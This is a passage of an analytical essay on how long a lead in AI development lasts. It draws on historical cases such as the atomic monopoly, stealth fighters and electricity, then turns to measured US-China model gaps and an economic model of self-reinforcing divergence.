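A more generous offer might have reduced the hostility, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme. Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and blamed the United States for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Stalin did move slightly in November 1946, when he agreed to add permanent international inspection to his own proposal, although within the Security Council, where he had a veto. But he was also trying to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and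 looking reasonable helped him do that. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without interference. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

The United States could also have tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, but for most of the monopoly it had too few bombs to be confident of success. According to government figures released later, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The American army was also sending its soldiers home, and as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains, officials feared the Soviet troops still in Europe and saw the bomb as their main protection against them. An atomic attack might have destroyed several Soviet cities, but the Soviet army might then have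 occupied Western Europe. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret policy paper for Truman, considered a surprise attack and advised against it, on the grounds that it would disgust many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but the military problem was much the same.

Threats didn't achieve much either. During the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States answered with an airlift of food and coal. The bomb clearly didn't let the United States dictate terms. It may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but we can't know what he would have done without it.

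Rules came after the monopoly had ended. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and is much weaker than the body Oppenheimer had imagined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five powers will pursue disarmament.

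The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the main draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the most important rule about nuclear weapons needed the consent of the rival that had ended the American monopoly. It also needed the consent of many countries without the bomb, which received concessions in return. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea joined but later left.

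American ideas did survive in these rules. Summerscales notes that later schemes have followed the 1946 plan in restricting nuclear materials more than knowledge. The treaty has also helped to keep the number of nuclear states to nine. But the United States had more to offer in 1968 than in 1946, including reactors and protection. Horowitz found that many countries able to build a bomb had chosen to rely on an American alliance instead. Some of what the United States offered backfired. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful nuclear programs and later built weapons.

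### When stolen plans are not enough

Germany copied the dreadnought and the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb, each within about five years. Gilli and Gilli argue that such cases are out of date because advanced weapons are now too complicated for followers to catch up easily.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter had 1,000 lines of software code in 1958, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015. Each added part can interfere with others, and tiny faults can ruin the whole machine. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Engineers learn to avoid such faults by trial and error, and much of what they know never gets into a blueprint. No single person knows more than a small part of it, so a rival can't get it through a spy or a defector.

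The main example is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. China's hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also had the wreck of an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it bought or licensed technology from Russia and other countries. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, still took about twenty years to develop. When the J-20 entered service in 2017, it was easier to detect than the F-22 from the side and rear. Its engines were also weaker, even though China had spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. One of the advanced engines China was developing for the J-20 exploded during a ground test.

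Comparing China with Germany can't fully separate the difficulty of the weapon from the strength of the copier. Germany in 1906 had some of the best steelworks and chemical plants in the world, while China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet designs on its own. Gilli and Gilli address this problem with a case in which the copier had every skill and every document. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and six years later its air force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the price of the 194 new aircraft it was considering.

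Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China ends in 2018. A more recent opinion piece in The Spectator, *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, argues that China has caught up with the West in military technology and may have passed it. That would still be consistent with Gilli and Gilli, who claimed that catching up would be slow and expensive, not that China was bound to fail. A lead of fifteen or twenty years over a determined and well-informed rival is still much longer than the one Britain had with the dreadnought.

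Their judgement of cheaper weapons now looks less accurate. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought with huge numbers of cheap drones. A follower that cannot copy the best aircraft may still change a war with simpler machines.

### Electricity and the armies that used it

Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies, which affect nearly everything an army does, follow a different pattern from single weapons. Their example is electricity.

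In the 1890s people expected electricity to produce spectacular weapons, such as rays that would destroy armies at a distance, but these never arrived. Electricity changed warfare through searchlights, telephones, radio and equipment for aiming naval guns, including those of the dreadnoughts. It also made factories more productive, so countries could build more weapons of every kind. These changes took decades. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, British warships began carrying radio in 1900, and the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The US Navy delayed full use of radio for about fifteen years, partly because senior officers feared it would weaken their authority at sea.

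Russia gained little from being first with one use of electricity. In 1904 its forces jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. Russian units sent radio orders that the Germans could read, and Germany captured about 100,000 men.

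Ding and Dafoe compare this with Russia's submarines to show that the country was not simply bad at adopting new technology. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign ones, and it launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. A navy could build good submarines with a small group of specialists, but an army needed a whole electrical industry to make full use of electricity. They conclude that technologies like electricity favour countries with broad civilian industries and may therefore strengthen powers that are already strong.

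This is one historical case, and Britain and Russia differed in many ways that submarines don't explain. Germany, the home of Siemens and AEG, had one of the world's best electrical industries and still lost the war. A strong industry can make a country's army more effective without giving the country control of the outcome.

### Which of these does AI resemble?

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb fits best if AI improves so suddenly that the leader gains a capability its rivals can't counter. The bomb gave the United States that kind of lead for four years, but it didn't give it control. To do that, AI would have to let the leader disarm a rival before the rival could retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).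 An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every enemy nuclear weapon at once, using a plan it could never fully test, while the defender used decoys, moved its weapons unpredictably and kept its systems off computer networks.

If Fearon is right, the bombs that followers built after 1949 would still protect their owners from a country with far better AI. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner would reply that a superintelligence might find methods that no defender has thought of. That is possible, but a government would need great confidence in an untested method before risking its cities on it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a rival might attack out of fear that such a method was close, even if it wasn't.

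The stealth fighter is a better comparison for people who think followers will struggle. Training the best AI models also takes large teams, expensive equipment and much practical knowledge that nobody writes down. But a thief who steals the plans of an F-22 still has to build the plane, whereas one who steals a finished AI model's parameters can run it on suitable chips. The thief would still lack the skill to make the next model. The tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe therefore does more to protect a developer's ability to keep improving than to protect any one of its products. Gilli and Gilli's argument fits advanced chip manufacturing much more closely, which Arbel and Tokson also found hard to copy.

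AI models themselves have so far spread more like dreadnoughts, with rivals who have enough money and engineers soon building their own. The leader can then stay ahead only by building more, as Britain did, but with computing power instead of shipyards. On this view, the country with the greatest industrial capacity has the advantage, whether or not it was first.

The histories of carriers, tanks and electricity suggest that whoever uses a technology best may matter more than whoever invented it. Among the scholars discussed here, comparing AI to these technologies has the widest support. Horowitz expects AI's many civilian uses to limit first-mover advantages, while Ding and Dafoe expect AI to favour militaries that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers. Horowitz thinks commercial AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, whereas Ding and Dafoe think the gap could remain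 or grow. But neither view implies that developing AI first is enough to secure an advantage.

The comparison with electricity is weakest on timing. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting in the early 2010s, its full military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Unlike electricity, AI can already do much of the programming and planning needed to adopt it, which may shorten the delay. Some delay may remain because senior officers can still refuse to change how they fight.

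A short lead in AI could bring dominance in one kind of conflict and almost no advantage in another, depending on how much small differences in capability matter. Where AI systems attack and defend the same computer networks, a small difference in skill might decide nearly every encounter. For planning supplies or designing a cheap drone, last year's model may do almost as well as this year's.

The nuclear case also suggests that a lead in AI may be hard to turn into agreed rules. The planners of 1946 relied on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and they are scarce for now. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspections would be more intrusive for AI. Nuclear plants are few, visible and easy to tell apart from most other industry.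 Civilian and military AI can be the same software, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on separate hardware. The cartel would need members from both sides of the rivalry, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

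## How long leads in AI last

Germany needed three to five years to match the British dreadnought, while AI developers now match one another's models within months. Estimates of the gap depend heavily on who measures it and how.

### The newest measurements

The usual way to measure a lead is to take the score of a follower's model on a set of tests and find the date when a leader's model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

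A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights (its trained parameters) on 4 November, Kimi was 64 days behind. A month later it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The measured gap will therefore be smaller just after a big Chinese release than just before it.

Comparing open models with closed ones is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. For each day, the research group Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score on Epoch's own index and counted how long ago the best American model had last scored about the same or lower. From 2023 to the end of 2025, China was seven months behind on average. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first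 overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, and never fell below four months. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models, now counting those from any country, had been four months behind on average since January.

Most estimates of how far open models lag have fallen since 2024. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was two to three and a half months by mid-2026. *Kimi K3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, judged that Moonshot's K3 model, released in July 2026, had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to about three to five. But the decline has not been steady. DeepSeek released R1 a month after V3, and Raschka's index put R1 130 days behind. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four the following spring.

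A national lead of several months is also much longer than any one company's lead. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, six weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the two models tied on Epoch's index with 166 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169, so neither company had a measurable lead over the other. A company that wants to decide how AI turns out by being first therefore faces closer competition from other companies in its own country than from China.

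### Why the measurements disagree

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. By yaroslavvb's count, it was 3.4 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four to five months old.

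Such differences arise partly because some tests are easier to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the internet. The private tests may also cover skills in which open models are weaker, so preparation may not explain the whole difference.

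DeepSeek R1, an open model, did much worse on an unfamiliar test than on popular ones. On Raschka's index, it matched a closed reasoning model after 130 days. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model, including R1, had caught up with OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML, a less common benchmark, after 11 months.

Imitation also raises scores on some tests more than on others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with R1's. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 69% of its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Someone who tested only mathematics would conclude that the smaller model had almost caught up.

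Good test scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff might do, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that none could reliably meet Epoch's standards, but that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. This suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in real work than on benchmarks. Measuring that gap in months would require giving the same tasks to older closed models.

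A small gap in test scores can also take a long time to close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", though it notes growing doubts about whether benchmarks are reliable. It found an American lead of only 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, as The Next Web reported in *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If scores near the top of a test are bunched together, a lead of a few points may still take months to close.

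Converting scores into a lag in months requires choosing which models to compare. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so the leader rarely has a model with exactly the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly more five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 slightly less eight months earlier. Comparing Kimi with Gemini gives a lag of five months, which is too short, while comparing it with GPT-5 gives eight, which is too long.

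### The gap in hacking

Cybersecurity deserves a separate measurement because a lead there could matter in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measures the gap using a version of Epoch's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. For earlier models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both measured gaps are near or below the bottom of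 his range.

Part of this gap may be deliberate. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before publishing its weights. If Moonshot kept a version without this change, that version is closer to the frontier in hacking than the public one.

A model that is half a year behind can also do harm. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A lead in hacking may help a country defend itself, but it doesn't keep dangerous skills from others for long.

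### What shortens a lead

Followers learn from published research and, as with o1, from just knowing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Copying can also take much less computing power than the original work. Epoch's rough guess is that R1 took a tenth as much as o1.

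But copying has limits. Epoch points out that even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to improve. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could learn everything they needed by copying. Leaders can also copy followers, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from.

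Staff who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from the leading AI companies, which probably helps the leaders at least as much as their rivals. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but rich companies also hire from poorer ones. Epoch estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

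Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a follower can learn from a better model than its own. Epoch's evidence is patchy, but it suggests that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold. Distillation also needs little text. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. If distillation made a follower's computing power four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times. Epoch doubts that it could close a tenfold gap completely, partly because models also learn to reason by trial and error on huge numbers of problems, and a follower still has to set up that training itself.

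In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. One unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, Reuters reported in November. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

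Chinese companies released no flagship models in the two months before Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which some people took as proof that they couldn't manage without distillation. Two months is too short a time to show that. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offers K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot released it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot also credits the earlier K3 to its own changes in the model's design. Neither point is strong evidence, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot could have used outputs it collected beforehand.

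The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes a middle position, arguing that Chinese companies have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and one near the frontier. This view fits Epoch's estimates better than either extreme. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* likewise says Z.ai has succeeded because it is very good at its work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. If the new defences hold and distillation matters as much as the official said, the gap should widen during 2027.

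Stealing a model's weights would help a rival more than distilling the model, which gives the rival only the answers that the leader is willing to sell. A rival with the weights could run the model, perhaps even before its release, without paying the leader and without the leader's safeguards. We can't infer from measured gaps how much theft has already happened, because a government with a stolen model has good reason to hide it.

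An open-weight release lets anyone legally download weights that they would otherwise have to steal. Any American company can download Kimi, so the six-month lag of Amazon's Ergo reflects what American developers of open models can build, not which models Americans can use. How much this helps followers in future depends on whether companies keep releasing weights. Baidu began to do so after R1's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta has changed its position more than once.

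### What lengthens a lead

Epoch considers computing power a leader's most important advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, which fits Anthropic's view that more chips lead to better methods.

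American AI companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, but are only a few months ahead in capabilities. Epoch thinks this lead has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has too. If so, American companies have to keep outspending their rivals many times over to maintain it.

Export controls account for some of the difference in computing power, but it is hard to tell how much. According to The Next Web, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so Chinese companies would probably buy fewer chips than American companies even without the controls. Some Chinese companies also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

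The controls may matter more as American companies open data centres with millions of chips each. In April 2026 Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quoted the head of Zhipu, who suspected it was widening. Kimi K3 came out three months later and narrowed the gap, according to Interconnects' estimate. This shows that a company with far fewer chips can gain ground, though one strong model doesn't refute a forecast for two or three years.

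A leader can also keep its best model private. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. Google let selected partners use Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before releasing it to the public. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Withholding a model loses the leader sales, so a company that needs money for more chips can't do it indefinitely unless the model speeds up its own research enough to make up for them.

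### From the public gap to the real one

The lead that matters most for control is between the best models that developers have, including private ones. Outsiders can estimate it by adding the leader's delay before release to the public gap. (Followers delay their releases too, which would shorten the lead, but the following example leaves that out.)

If the leader keeps each new model private for two months, Epoch's public gap of four months means a real lead of six months. If a rival steals the leader's best private model a month after the leader finishes it and takes another month to get it running, the rival has that model two months after the leader did, four months sooner than it would have without the theft.

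With the same assumptions about the theft, other plausible figures give very different leads:

| Public gap | Delay before release | Real lead | Time saved by theft | Lead after theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out) | Half a month | 2.5 months | Half a month | 2 months |
| 4 months (Epoch's average for early 2026) | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
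| 10 months (the high end on private tests) | 4 months | 14 months | 12 months | 2 months |

Theft shortens the longest lead most, because the lead that remains depends only on the age of the stolen model and the time it takes to install. The rival's gain is temporary, though. In the middle row, the stolen model will be six months out of date after another four months, and by then the rival would have built an equally good one itself. The effect lasts longer if the rival uses the stolen model to speed up its own research.

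Anthropic wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months. Only the estimate in the bottom row reaches that range, and it depends on the private tests being right and on the leader holding its models back for as long as OpenAI held back o3. A lead of six months is more plausible. That is very little time to write laws or negotiate a treaty, but it is within the range that Kokotajlo thought might be enough for dominance if AI sped up progress dramatically.

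## When a lead grows instead of fading

A six-month lead matters much more if it widens every year than if rivals soon close it. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, used his February 2026 model of decisive economic advantage to work out when each would happen. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, a decisive economic advantage concerns only income, and its holder may or may not be able to dominate anyone.

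### Three gaps between two economies

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and begins once AI can do any job a person can. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work they give it) and hardware (how much computing capacity can run it). He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

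Three equations give the rate at which each gap changes:

change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Δx, Δz and Δh are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Δy is the gap in income. The other symbols stand for forces that widen or narrow the gaps:

| Symbol | Meaning | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
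| λx | How the technology gap affects itself: it fades if λx is negative (followers copy) and feeds on itself if λx is positive (better AI speeds up AI research) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
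| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.1 |

The first equation uses a "min" because developers learn only from AI that is running, and an economy can't run more AI than its hardware allows. The "max" in the second equation slows deployment when the leader reaches that limit.

If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income advantage over a rival is its technology advantage multiplied by its deployment advantage. A leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment has six times the income.

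### How a lead can grow without self-improvement

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and each gap would fade if nothing else affected it, so λx and λz are both negative. The technology gap then widens only if learning from deployment adds more to it than copying takes away:

β·Δz > |λx|·Δx

The deployment gap widens only if better technology adds more to it than imitation takes away:

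ρ·Δx > |λz|·Δz

Multiply the two left sides and the two right sides, cancel Δx and Δz, and the result is

βρ > λxλz

If this condition holds, the two gaps end up growing together. If the right side is larger, both gaps eventually close.

Sytsma gives an example he calls the development flywheel, in which β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year. The left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows even though followers are copying quickly. With enough hardware, both gaps would double about once a year. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio between the leader and its rival. A leader twice as good as its rival would be four times as good a year later and sixteen times as good the year after that. Growth this fast comes partly from the simplicity of the equations. If followers caught up faster the further behind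 they were, the gap might level off at a very large size.

In another example, the scaling wall, AI learns little from being used (β = 0.05), better AI does little to increase its use (ρ = 0.1), and both gaps fade at 0.25 a year. The lead shrinks because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is far below 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The gaps halve about every four years, so a twofold lead falls to 1.4-fold in that time.

The flywheel would soon need more chips than the leader has. Deployment could then grow only as fast as hardware, which the leader buys with its extra income, and the condition for divergence becomes

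βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gap still widens, but it takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. The shortage slows the leader, but it also hurts the follower, which has less income to spend on chips. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

The economy with the best AI doesn't necessarily win. In the flywheel example, the sum of the technology gap and the deployment gap grows over time. A country that is ahead by 0.2 in technology but behind by 0.3 in deployment has a total of −0.1, so its rival pulls away. This could happen in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, in which China has nearly equal AI and puts it to use faster. Sytsma thinks China's ability to deploy and build on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

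### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drew most of the values at random from the ranges in the table, and followed each run for 20 years. He also varied how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. With fast investment, the runs ended like this:

| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
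|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

With slow investment, the share reaching a hundredfold gap rises from 39% to 58%. At that gap, a leader that put 10% of its income into hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly affects how often the gap closes. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and a longer head start only gives the feedback a larger initial lead to amplify. Where leads fade, the first mover will lose its lead even with a two-year head start.

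Sytsma counts the runs in the third column as decisive economic advantages because the feedback favours the leader, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that better AI sped up the leader's AI research. These runs reached the gap in about ten years on average. Of the other 82, the hardware moat produced 80 and the flywheel alone produced two. Sytsma puts their typical time at about 14.5 years.

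He then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The most forceful policy, strong denial, cuts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, strong denial kept the gap below that size until year 20 in 12% of runs with self-reinforcing progress and 93% of runs without it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did so in under 1% and 19%, respectively.

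The 93% comes from only about 80 runs. Many of them would have reached a hundredfold gap late in the 20 years, so delaying it by a few years counted as preventing it. Acting earlier helps most when progress is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it starts while the gap is still small.

It is also unclear how a real follower would carry out this policy. The United States is the leader, and it and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so China can't deny chips to American companies the way Washington can deny them to Chinese ones.

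### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so five out of eight draws were positive. In this model, any positive λx makes the gap diverge whatever the other values are, so more than 60% of the runs diverge by assumption.

If the draws were spread evenly, λx would be positive in about 2,500 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs and negative in about 1,500. A hundredfold gap emerged in 1,942 of the positive runs, or about 78%, and in 82 of the negative runs, or about 5%. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance that progress is self-reinforcing (positive λx) should expect a hundredfold gap about 24% of the time, compared with 51% across all the runs.

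The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma admits that he has no evidence for either and lets both run from 0 to 1, while the deployment and technology gaps never fade faster than 0.36 a year. About 86% of the draws with a negative λx still satisfy βρ > λxλz. A shortage of hardware stops most of those leads from growing very large. The simulations therefore show that a lead could become enormous without recursive self-improvement, but not how likely that is.

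The highest value of λx has its own problem. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, but American and Chinese developers are now a few months apart, so the follower would probably automate its own research soon after the leader does.

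*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a more realistic follower, which starts six months behind the leader. The follower learns from the leader and also does its own research, which speeds up as its AI improves. When both sides have this feedback loop, the leader's only advantage is being further along the same path, as with Bostrom's cyclists.

A leader's hardware advantage may also be easier to overcome than Sytsma's model implies, because the model assumes that an economy buys hardware out of its own income. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI companies get most of their money from investors who expect future profits. A follower with rich investors or a determined government could keep buying chips for years while earning much less than the leader. Export controls might stop it, but the lead would then depend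 on the leader's government rather than on the follower's lower income.

### Income is not control

Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend. This assumption is least certain in the runs with self-reinforcing progress, which produce the most extreme leads.

Sytsma also leaves out other countries, alliances and trade, which in Davidson's model could let the rest of the world outgrow the United States. In Sytsma's model, neither government reacts to the widening gap except through the policies he tests. A real government that saw its rival's income reach ten times its own would probably respond, for example by taxing foreign AI, seizing data centres on its territory or preparing for war.

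Even a very rich leader might not get its way. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income could still have nuclear weapons and ignore the leader's safety rules. Sytsma likewise notes that his model traces income gaps and does not measure military or geopolitical power. His model covers only one of the four kinds of control, staying ahead.

### Does AI research feed on itself yet?

Self-reinforcing progress accounts for nearly all the extreme gaps in the simulations, so it matters a lot whether it is happening. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI able to automate AI research could set off a runaway loop even if nobody built more chips. Based on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, they conclude that the loop could be strong enough to overcome the usual tendency of research to get harder as people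 use up the easy ideas.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. If three years of progress took one year, a six-month lead would be worth 18 months of progress at the recent pace.

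Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether the loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. This is very close to asking whether λx is positive. If two developers have equal resources and are on the same path, the leader improves by a larger percentage each year only if progress speeds up as AI gets better. If the other developer can also copy the leader, the speed-up has to be stronger still.

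In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index of AI capability. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain has to lead to another 1% improvement in algorithms. They assume this takes about 1% more research effort, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Each point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

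They estimate that the real figure has recently been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. The researchers think even fourfold is probably too high, so by this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

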